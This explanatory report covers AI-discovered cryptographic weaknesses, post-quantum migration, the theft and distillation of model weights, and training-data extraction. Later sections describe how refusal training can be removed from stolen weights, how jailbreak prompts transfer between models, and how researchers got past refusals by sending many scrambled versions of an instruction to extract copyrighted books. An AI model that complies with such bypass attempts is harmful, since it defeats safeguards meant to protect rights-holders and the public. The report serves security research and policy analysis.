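Rumours had been circulating since the Guardian reported on 28 November that AI companies were holding back significant findings about cryptography. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), speculation grew when 21 cryptographers announced the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Anthropic had sent some of them drafts of its work on lattice cryptography on 16 November.

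On Monday 30 November Anthropic published that work, which includes a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, the regularly structured kind on which ML-KEM and its companion for digital signatures, ML-DSA, both rely. As the problem gets larger, the algorithm's running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks. An attack with this advantage can still be slow at the sizes people use. For example, a method that takes 10³⁰⁰ × *n* steps grows far more slowly than one that takes 2ⁿ, but it takes more steps for every *n* up to about 1,000. CIRG estimated that attacking the deployed versions would take at least 10³⁰¹ quantum operations.

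Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. It became somewhat less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices, and CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack. The group recommended that users continue the migration, choose the strongest settings their systems support and combine methods based on different mathematics. NIST has already picked a backup, HQC, that does not use lattices. An adversary with archived ML-KEM traffic therefore gained a small reason to keep it but no way to read it.

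On Wednesday 2 December, NSA told the operators of US national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. One reason it gave was that AI companies had told the government about new findings that weaken some of the cryptography in use today. In a joint statement the same day, NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The agencies had consulted the companies about this assessment. Their wording is consistent with an attack that is still slow, or with one that works now but that few could afford. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's guidance within hours.

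Neither text named a company or an algorithm, and some early coverage filled in those details from Monday's news. Otto (2026) wrote in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the push followed Anthropic's disclosures about ML-KEM and ML-DSA. There were already reasons to doubt the connection. NSA was telling people to adopt the same standards that the lattice papers concerned, and Matishak and Martin noticed that the agency had referred to companies in the plural and left its lattice-based standards unchanged.

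In its accompanying advisory, as Schneier quotes it, NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves "other than P-384 or P-521", two of the larger ones, which implicitly marked the common 256-bit curves for removal. NSA also accepted 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, infers that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. Schneier added on 3 December that a reliable source had told him P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken. He warned that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet exploit the weakness in a working system.

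Others disagreed about RSA. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Soghoian, who reports this, was among the first to distinguish clearly between the lattice papers and the undisclosed findings. He also noticed that when NIST declared confidence in its post-quantum standards on 3 December, it seemed to be referring only to the published papers.

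On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI clarified that NSA's announcement referred to weaknesses their researchers had separately found in current cryptography, which were unrelated to the lattice papers. NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so the public still doesn't know which algorithms are weaker or how much work an attack would take.

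### What the undisclosed weaknesses do to the forecast

If the guesses about 256-bit curves are right, the break could come much sooner. Suppose an attack with ordinary computers becomes practical in two years instead of eight. A financial record sent today, which would no longer have needed secrecy after eight years, would be exposed for five years. The bank's three-year migration would end a year after the break, and during that year an adversary could read the bank's traffic on the day it was sent.

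Traffic under a hybrid key exchange is much better protected. The most common hybrid pairs X25519, a 256-bit curve, with ML-KEM, so breaking the curve alone does not expose the traffic. NSA used to advise against this combination for national security systems and now permits it. Valsorda, whom Schneier quotes, takes the change as a sign of how much of a hurry the agency is in.

Until December, most forecasts of *z* were about hardware. An organisation now also has to account for the chance of a mathematical advance. If it puts the chance of a quantum break within ten years at 40% and that of an independent mathematical break at 20%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 52%. The 20% is only an illustration, and nobody outside the companies and the government has good grounds for choosing a figure. NIST has asked cryptographers to reconsider how long the older methods will remain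 adequate, but has not given a figure.

The public also may not hear of a break when it happens. Soghoian raises the possibility that NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. He has no evidence that it did, but he points out that the last American code-breaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. A foreign service that found the same weaknesses would have strong reason to stay silent. The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States may make similar discoveries, and Schneier expects openly available AI models to catch up in a few months. For planning, *z* should be the date on which the adversary can read the traffic, which may come well before any public announcement.

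### Migration deadlines and progress

The main American deadlines come from NIST and from Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June 2026. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out how NIST will retire the older public-key methods. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at all key sizes after 2030, meaning users may continue with them at their own risk. NIST will disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

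| Who | What | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of new equipment for US national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms in every new purchase | From 1 January 2027 |
| Google | Its own migration | 2029 |
| US agencies, for their most important systems | Post-quantum key exchange | 2030 |
| US agencies, for their most important systems | Post-quantum digital signatures | 2031 |
| US and British cybersecurity authorities | General goal for the upgrade | Start of 2031 |
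| US agencies | Everything else | 2035 |

The dates for US agencies follow Matishak and Martin. Otto instead reports that the order moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, which seems to conflate the important systems with the rest. The joint American and British goal comes from ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

It makes sense to replace key exchange before signatures, because an adversary who breaks a key exchange in 2034 can read messages recorded in 2026, while a forged signature is useful only as long as people still trust the old method. Replacing signatures a month before the break would therefore be soon enough. NSA makes an exception for firmware signatures, because some chips can't be switched to a new signature method while they are in service.

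None of these dates is based on how long the information an agency sends must stay secret. An agency that finishes in 2030 has a *y* of about four years, so information that must stay secret for seven years is safe only if the encryption holds for at least 11. For a system that waits until 2035, it would have to hold for at least 16. NIST seems to accept that the timetable is too slow. According to Soghoian, it said on 3 December, about five weeks after releasing the October report, that it would soon publish a more aggressive one.

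Most human traffic on Cloudflare's network already has post-quantum protection, largely because a few companies control most browsers and a large share of web servers, and can update them without asking anyone. Elsewhere the work has hardly begun. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked whether 24 agencies had listed their vulnerable cryptography in order of priority, estimated the cost of migration, and tested the new methods. Muncaster reports that none had fully done all three. Some may have caught up since the auditors first sent them the findings in September 2025, but the auditors blamed a shortage of expertise, which is unlikely to have been resolved in a year.

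Even an agency with money and staff can't do everything at once. In R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), Mark Dalton finds that many of the steps in NSA's instructions will take months or years. Some must also happen in order, since nobody can issue new certificates before setting up the authorities that sign them. As of September, only 16 post-quantum products had the certification that federal buyers need. Dalton wants agencies to begin immediately but warns that trying to finish immediately would cause outages, a worry Soghoian shares. Three years looks like an optimistic estimate for *y* in the inequality if an organisation doesn't yet know where its encryption is.

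### Who bears the loss

Bellovin writes in SMBlog that NSA wants to keep some of its secrets for 75 years or more, and that its threat model is probably not the reader's. He is not much worried that someone might read his Amazon purchases in 75 years, and most intercepted traffic is probably of similarly little concern. NSA is also unusual because it decides when its systems migrate and is itself harmed when its secrets get out, whereas for most other information the custodian makes that decision and the harm falls on someone else.

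The hospital's patients are the clearest example. They don't know which key exchange the hospital uses and would have trouble finding anyone there who does. The hospital decides when to do the work and pays for it, while the patients face 17 to 20 years of exposure.

A genome also exposes people who were never patients. Parents and children share half of their DNA, and first cousins about an eighth. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018), Erlich and colleagues searched a database of 1.28 million people and found that about 60% of searches for Americans of European descent would turn up a third cousin or closer relative. Such a match is often enough to identify the person behind an anonymous sample. A relative of the patient in the earlier example could be identifiable in 2040 from a file sent in 2022, even without any contact with the hospital.

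For people who give information in confidence, the consequences can be much worse. Soviet officials made the mistake that let analysts read the Venona cables, but the agents named in them suffered for it. Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist, appeared in messages from 1944. British police arrested him in 1950, and he went to prison. A journalist's source might similarly depend on an editor's choice of software, or a dissident abroad on a charity's.

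Ordinary citizens have even less choice, since the law obliges them to give information to the state. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people, including many, such as applicants' spouses, who had never applied for a government job. The thieves took readable files, so better encryption in transit would not have helped, but the case shows that foreign services want this sort of material.

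Custodians also have little financial reason to hurry. Suppose a hospital could finish its migration a year earlier for $500,000, and that it sends 100,000 records in that year. Say there is a 2% chance that an adversary recorded any given one, a 50% chance that the encryption breaks before the record lapses, and an average cost to the patient of $1,000 if both happen. The expected loss to patients is

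100,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $1 million

which is twice the cost of the work. But a passive tap leaves no trace, and by the time the harm appears the hospital may have merged or closed. If patients could trace one case in twenty back to the hospital and recover their loss, its own expected cost would be only $50,000, and it would wait. The figures are invented, and the chance of recording matters most. At 0.2% the early migration would not be worth its price even to the patients, which is why Bellovin's relaxed view is reasonable for most data. It is much less reasonable for an embassy's doctor or a clinic near a military base, where the chance of a recording is far higher.

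People will bear more of the loss if their custodians migrate late, which depends partly on where they live. Bouke rated 57 countries and other actors on whether they could design, build or test post-quantum cryptography themselves. Twenty could, and another 11 had strong general skills in cryptography but no control over the post-quantum kind. He rated one of the remaining 26 ready to adopt methods from abroad and the other 25 dependent. He chose the sample deliberately and does not offer it as a ranking. A second person who scored the same evidence agreed with him substantially but not completely.

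"Dependent" is a judgement about a country's control, so it is an imperfect guide to its exposure. A country with no cryptographers of its own still gets ML-KEM when its citizens update their browsers, but somebody has to decide to upgrade its tax office and hospital networks and pay for the work. Bouke found that most countries outside the leading group have a general cybersecurity strategy that does not mention post-quantum cryptography. Among the core Arab countries in his study, only the United Arab Emirates has a binding requirement.

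The same division exists between large and small organisations within a country. Segal expects small firms to benefit when their cloud providers migrate, but expects those that keep critical data on their own networks to struggle. A family doctor who uses a large provider's online record system may already have post-quantum protection without knowing it, while one who sends files through a ten-year-old device will probably have to replace the device.

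Such a practice could now follow the advice of Europol, the European Union's police agency. Muncaster reports that Europol recommends upgrading to TLS 1.3, enforcing forward secrecy, and deleting sensitive data that an organisation no longer needs. Deleting a file can't remove a recording that an adversary already holds, but it prevents the file from being sent over the network again in later backups.

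## How copies of model weights are taken, and how their value changes

Model weights lose value to an adversary as other developers build better models or give comparable ones away, whereas a patient's genetic result from 2022 will be just as sensitive in 2040, whatever other results exist by then. An adversary wants the weights for what the model can do, so the value of a copy depends on how long the adversary must wait to use it. That wait depends on how the adversary got the copy.

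An attacker can record encrypted weights as they cross a network, steal a readable file of the weights, or train another model on the model's answers without copying the weights. Only the first method is harvest now, decrypt later, and it has the least public evidence.

### Recording a transfer

Suppose a developer has trained a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and sends it to a rented data centre abroad. The file is 2 terabytes, so the transfer takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. An intelligence service with a tap on the cable records it, and can keep the recording in cloud storage for ten years for about $243. If the whole file crosses in one TLS 1.3 session, the service will have to recover only one secret to decrypt it, because the software derives all later keys in the session from the first.

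Developers can split a large transfer over many parallel connections, often just for speed. With 64 connections, each carries about 31 gigabytes and has its own key exchange. At the earlier figure of ten minutes per key, one machine would recover all 64 secrets in under 11 hours. Splitting therefore does little against an adversary that has recorded every connection, but it makes a complete recording harder to get, because the connections may leave by different cables. An adversary with a 99% chance of capturing each connection has a 53% chance of capturing all 64. With a 90% chance for each, it has about one chance in a thousand. These figures assume that the misses are independent, whereas a real tap would probably miss everything on one route. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a partial copy of a model is worth far less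 than a complete one. However, a developer that sends the same weights to ten data centres gives the adversary ten chances to record them, and one recording may fill the gaps in another.

Traffic inside a data centre is harder to record than traffic between sites, because it travels over short cables in a guarded building. An adversary would need an insider or control of the network equipment. Many clusters also leave internal traffic unencrypted for speed, so an adversary with that access could read the weights without waiting for a quantum computer. Recording encrypted weights to decrypt later therefore makes sense mainly on the long lines between sites. Some operators encrypt their private links between sites with symmetric keys that staff install at both ends, which leaves no public-key exchange to attack.

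Intelligence agencies have targeted links of this kind before. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ had tapped the private lines that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their data centres. Those lines carried unencrypted data at the time, and Google hurried to encrypt its own. Nobody has published evidence that a state has recorded an encrypted transfer of model weights. The concern rests on the low cost of recording, intelligence services' known interest in such links, and the obvious appeal of the contents.

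### Stealing a file that works

The theft of readable weights is better documented, although the known cases are mostly minor. In October 2022 NovelAI, a company that sells AI-written stories and anime-style pictures, disclosed a breach of its code repositories, and the weights of its image model soon circulated on file-sharing networks. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of LLaMA, a Meta language model, about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. The LLaMA and Mistral copies came from people the developers had trusted with the weights, so better encryption would not have prevented those leaks.

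In the latest case, Fireworks AI, a start-up whose machines other companies use to run and train models, suffered two breaches in October 2026. On 9 November it said that the attackers had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports from the company's notice that the incomplete models were unfinished model weights. Fireworks did not say how much of this material the attackers copied or how good the models were.

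The attackers were probably not looking for weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes a financially motivated group and a wider run of attacks in which criminals steal login credentials for AI services and resell the access. Google's investigators found victims with fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Stolen access has advantages for a criminal over stolen weights because the victim pays for the computers and the model is always the current one. But the criminal loses access when the victim notices, while nobody can revoke a stolen copy of the weights.

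None of these thefts took the finished weights of a leading laboratory's best model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) cites the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies, but that case concerned the design of Google's chips and data centres. A foreign intelligence service that had stolen a leading model would keep quiet, and the developer might not know, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Developers also cannot rely on the size of the file to expose a theft, because Brown and colleagues found that weights can be compressed much further than they usually are.

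### Training on a model's stored answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The trainer sends many prompts to the stronger model, stores the answers, and adjusts the weaker model's weights to make similar answers more likely. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but outsiders can also distil a developer's model cheaply. In March 2023, a Stanford team used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to turn the smallest LLaMA model into a passable chat assistant, Alpaca, for less than $600.

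Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing this to its model Claude on a much larger scale, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The laboratories concentrated on what Claude did better than its rivals, such as writing code and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

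Anthropic competes with these companies, campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, and published its conclusions without the account records behind them. But others have made similar accusations, and it is hard to doubt that large-scale distillation happens. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google reported distillation attacks in the same month, including one that sent 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini. On 8 September 2026, CISA, NSA and the FBI named six Chinese companies, which they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. MeriTalk lists the six as Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three that Anthropic accused.

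How much distillation helps is less certain. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share is about 300 million tokens, a small fraction of the trillions used to train a large model, though Alpaca suggests that a modest number of well-chosen examples can change a model's behaviour considerably. Brown and colleagues observe that models distilled through queries typically do much worse than the original. Distillation therefore yields a partial imitation and is not equivalent to taking the weights, which RAND describes as encoding the model's core capabilities.

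A collection of all 16 million exchanges, at about 9 kilobytes each, would fill roughly 150 gigabytes, which cost less than $2 a year to store in the cloud. The account holder can read every answer immediately, because it is one end of the encrypted connection and the service decrypts the answers for it. Neither post-quantum key exchange nor better disk encryption would prevent this. The holder can reuse the collection to train each new model it builds.

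The answers lose value as newer models come out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. More than half presumably still went to older models, so their answers still had some use. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April 2026 memo that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves. His argument holds for companies that need fresh answers to keep up, but better detection does not remove the answers they have already stored or the models they have already trained.

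### How soon a free model catches up

A stolen model loses much of its value once anyone can download an equally good one. Several groups have measured how far the best closed models are ahead of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that open-weight models lagged behind the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026, on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 with that of earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The tests were short exercises and a simulated attack on a company network. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, tested the same model. Epoch AI's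 *Open-weight models* gives the most recent figure, dated 16 October, for the next version, GLM-5.3.

| Who measured | What they tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
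| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. A likely reason is that developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. The longer figure is probably the better guide for a thief who needs the model for real work.

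These measurements also compare an open model with the older closed model it matches, whereas the holder of stolen weights needs to know how long it will take for a free model to match *today's* best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a popular index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, when the best closed model already scored 60. Nobody could predict from that 3.4-month lag when a free model would reach 60. AISI similarly warns that the lag it measured does not predict how soon open models will reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

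GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap heavily, but someone who stole GPT-5 on its release day had at most about eight months before a free model did roughly as well. A thief who takes a model before its release also gains whatever time the developer spends testing it.

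### What keeps old weights useful

As hardware gets cheaper, more people can run a stolen model. Two terabytes of weights need at least 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which most small groups can't afford. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos (2023), in *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, found that the computing power per dollar of AI processors doubles about every two years. At that rate, a cluster that costs $1 million in 2026 would cost about $250,000 in 2030.

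But the same processors also run newer models, which do the same work for less. AISI compared the cost of using two models on hacking exercises that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, each task cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months later and performed about as well on such exercises. Part of that gap is the seller's margin, which a thief with its own machines would not pay. Even so, hardware prices fall too slowly to explain a roughly 45-fold drop in five months. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If a group waits until hardware is cheap enough to run a large stolen model, a smaller, free model will probably have surpassed it by then.

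Better prompting and tools can improve a model's performance without changing its weights. A week after the LLaMA leak, a programmer released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as giving a model tools or letting it check several attempts. Most improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. When a technique involved further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original.

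More recently, researchers have measured models' hacking ability by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes half the time. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of work by the research group Lyptus, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours. When the researchers let it retry the tasks it had failed, with up to 10 million tokens for each, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours without any change to the weights.

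The horizons of new models have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours is 1.76 doublings, so a larger budget improved the old weights by about as much as ten months of progress in new models. The retries will have inflated the result somewhat, since a second attempt at a failed task can only raise the score. Newer models also benefit from a larger budget, so the extra spending makes a stolen model more capable but may not improve its rank at all.

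A thief can also remove a model's safeguards, on the day of the theft or at any later time. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse and ban users, but it can do neither with a copy on someone else's machine. The copy still has its refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but AISI reports that anyone with the weights can often reverse this easily. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues did so for a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. It cost them less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

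Old weights may also help someone attack the models that replace them. The holder can search for prompts that defeat the safeguards for as long as they like, unseen by the developer, and then try the successful ones on the current model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that prompts developed on small open models worked in most cases on GPT-3.5, in about half on GPT-4, and in only about 2% on Claude 2. The researchers suspected that the prompts worked better on the GPT models because the main open model they used had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. A successor that shares training data or methods with a stolen model may be even more similar to it, and so open to the same attacks. This inference rests on one set of results from models that are now old, and developers have since trained against attacks of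 this kind. If it holds, stolen weights keep part of their value until the developer changes how it builds its models.

### A half-life for stolen weights

A simple way to describe the loss of value is

*V*(*t*) = *V*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *V*₀ is the value of the weights on the day of the theft, *t* is the time since then, and *h* is the half-life, the time it takes the value to fall by half.

The hacking figures give one rough estimate of *h*. If the best model's horizon doubles every 5.7 months, a stolen model's horizon halves every 5.7 months as a share of the best model's. After two years, that share would be about 5%. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 was 9.8 months, and at that rate the share after two years would be about 18%. Nobody knows whether a stolen model's usefulness to a thief falls at the same rate as this share, so the table covers a wider range.

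| Half-life | Value left after 6 months | After 2 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 6% | 0.002% |
| 1 year | 71% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 2 years | 84% | 50% | 6% |

In the earlier example, an adversary might wait eight years for a quantum computer. By then, a recorded transfer of weights would have lost about 94% of its value, even with a generous half-life of two years. If the recently discovered weaknesses in current cryptography let an ordinary computer decrypt the recording in two years, between 6% and 50% of the value would remain, depending on the half-life. Mosca's inequality requires a shelf life. Weights have no clear expiry date, but a custodian could set one by choosing a threshold for their remaining value. With a half-life of one year, weights fall below a tenth of their original value after three years and four months.

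The formula also gives the total benefit from holding a readable copy, *V*₀ × *h*/ln 2. With a half-life of six months, the total equals 8.7 months of use at full value. The thief gets half of it in the first six months and three quarters in the first year.

The actual value of stolen weights falls less smoothly than this curve. It drops suddenly when someone publishes a comparable model, and may drop to nothing for a thief who only wanted a substitute for paid access. Better tools can also slow the decline or reverse it. If the value would otherwise halve every 12 months, but better tools double what the holder can do with the weights every 18 months, the half-life becomes 36 months, since 1/12 − 1/18 = 1/36. If tools improved faster than the value decayed, the weights would gain value. That could last a while, but not long if everyone else's models benefit from the same tools. The holder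 of an encrypted copy can't use any of this value until the encryption is broken.

The formula fails most seriously for tasks whose difficulty is fixed. A model that can find its way through a particular factory's control system in 2026 can still do so in 2029 if the factory hasn't changed its software, even if stronger models exist by then. The model's value for that task stays level, much like that of a medical record, until the defender acts, and then falls at once instead of decaying gradually.

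### Whether obsolescence removes the danger

The argument that stolen models are hardly worth protecting, because they are obsolete within a year, is largely right for weights that an adversary cannot decrypt for years. Someone who copied GPT-4's weights in March 2023 but could not decrypt them until August 2025 would then have had a model that scores 126 on Epoch AI's index. That same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a free model that scores 141 and took less than a quarter of the computation to train. The thief would have gained nothing except any private text the old weights had retained from training and whatever they revealed about OpenAI's methods.

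The argument is much weaker for a readable copy, because its holder doesn't have to wait. Eight months is a long time for a state's hackers to have a model that can do things no free model can. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can use the best closed systems to prepare, before people can use the same abilities without safeguards. Defenders lose that time against an adversary who steals the weights on release day, even though everyone else catches up later.

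A model can be dangerous even if it is behind the best. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, half a year behind the leading closed models in hacking, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A stolen model of the same ability could presumably do this too, but the theft would add little danger because anyone can download GLM-5.3. The added danger comes from whatever ability the stolen model has beyond the best free model, and that lead shrinks as free models improve.

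The gap between a stolen model and the best free one closes because companies keep publishing model weights for free. In AISI's 2025 measurements, free models lagged in hacking ability by six to ten months. Published weights cannot be recalled, so the best free model will not get worse, but the lag could lengthen again if governments restricted publication or the companies that publish weights decided to sell access instead. A stolen model would then hold its value for longer, and a custodian that had assumed a half-life of six months would have protected it too lightly.

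### Models that can break cryptography

A model that can find weaknesses in cryptography could be worth more to a stockpiler than its rank suggests. An adversary with the weights of the unreleased models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing might be able to find the same weaknesses in internet cryptography that the companies' researchers found, and then read traffic it had recorded years earlier.

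The usual depreciation would hardly matter to this adversary, which needs the model only until it has a working attack. It then has the method permanently, even if the model is obsolete a month later. Both companies are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with attacks on widely used cryptography, but these would not stop the adversary, since it could try to train the refusals away. This threat is a sensible reason for the companies to have tightened security around their most capable models.

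The adversary would need a readable copy of the weights. If it only has a recording encrypted with the cryptography that the model can break, it could not decrypt the model without already having the attack it wanted the model to find. Running the model might also not be enough. The companies' researchers chose the problems and recognised the results, so an adversary would need mathematicians who could do the same, as well as a great deal of computing power. A few pages describing the attack would be far more useful than 2 terabytes of weights, and much easier to steal. The companies have restricted access to those findings too.

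How much an adversary gains from stolen weights depends on how soon it could have found the weaknesses without them. If Schneier is right that openly available models will catch up within a few months, the theft would give the adversary a lead of only those months. That lead makes almost no difference for a genetic result recorded in 2022, which a foreign service might read in early 2027 instead of that autumn. It matters far more for traffic that organisations are still sending under the old encryption methods. Many hospitals and government agencies will need years to replace those methods, so an adversary with a head start could read their messages on the day they were sent.

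## Training data that stays sensitive longer than the model lasts

Medical records stay sensitive far longer than model weights stay valuable. In April 2026, medical data on all 500,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research database, appeared for sale on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. According to bne IntelliNews' *UK Biobank data breach sees participant research data listed* (2026), the volunteers were 40 to 69 when they joined between 2006 and 2010, so the youngest are still in their fifties.

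AFP's *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China* (2026) reports that three Chinese research institutions had downloaded the data legitimately, so they already had readable copies. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* describes the data as de-identified and says that Alibaba swiftly removed the listings, but removing them did not delete the copies the sellers still had. Firms that keep old records for others are targets too. Greig's *Health data of more than 9.5 million people leaked* (2026) describes a theft in December 2025 from Aesto, which moves and archives patient records for clinics that change their software.

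### How long different data stays sensitive

An AI developer's training collection can mix material with very different shelf lives. Nobody has measured these periods, so the table gives rough judgements.

| Material | How long exposure can do harm | What ends the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes and health records | The person's lifetime, and longer for genomes | Almost nothing |
| Private messages | Years to decades | The people involved die or stop caring |
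| Proprietary code and documents | Usually a few years | The owner replaces or publishes them |
| Licensed books and archives | Until copyright expires | Little secrecy to begin with, since anyone can buy a copy |
| Hazardous technical material | From weeks to indefinitely | A patch, a vaccine or another defence |
| Public web text | Hardly at all | It was never secret |

Conversations with AI systems belong in the same category as private messages if a developer trains on them. For licensed books, the harm is lost sales, and an adversary that only wants to read a novel has no reason to steal it. Hazardous material varies most in how long it stays sensitive. A description of a software flaw loses its use once everyone has installed the fix, while instructions for making a poison may stay useful indefinitely. Public web text is not sensitive, with the important exception of pages that their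 owners have since taken down.

### What the trained model keeps

A thief who copies the stored dataset gets every record exactly, but a model trained on it holds much less. Google trained Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, on 13 trillion tokens, or about 58 terabytes of text. Its 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousandth of the size of the text, so even with good compression the model can retain only a small part of it word for word.

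Models memorise text more readily if it appears many times in the training data, and larger models memorise more. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of ratings on the website Goodreads and how much of its text they could recover from models. This is mildly reassuring about private records, which are seldom popular, but models can memorise rare text too. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that appeared in only one training document.

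A model's partial retention of its training data matters because developers copy weights to more places than they copy datasets, and sometimes publish them. Someone who has only the model can attempt extraction, which means getting it to reproduce text from its training data. They can also attempt membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of HIV patients, confirming that a person's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

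### Recovering books from models in service

Books make good test material because researchers can compare a model's output with the original. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent thousands of scrambled versions of the instruction, with odd capitals and swapped characters, until one worked. Once a model complied, they asked it to continue, sometimes hundreds of times, without supplying any more of the book.

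They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter novel, the best runs gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

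The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most of the other attempts recovered a tenth of the book or less, even though the researchers had mainly picked books that an open-weight model was known to have memorised. They recovered nothing from a novel published after the models were trained, as expected. The experiment shows that a model can store an entire famous book, but it is weak evidence that a model would store a document that appeared only once in the training data.

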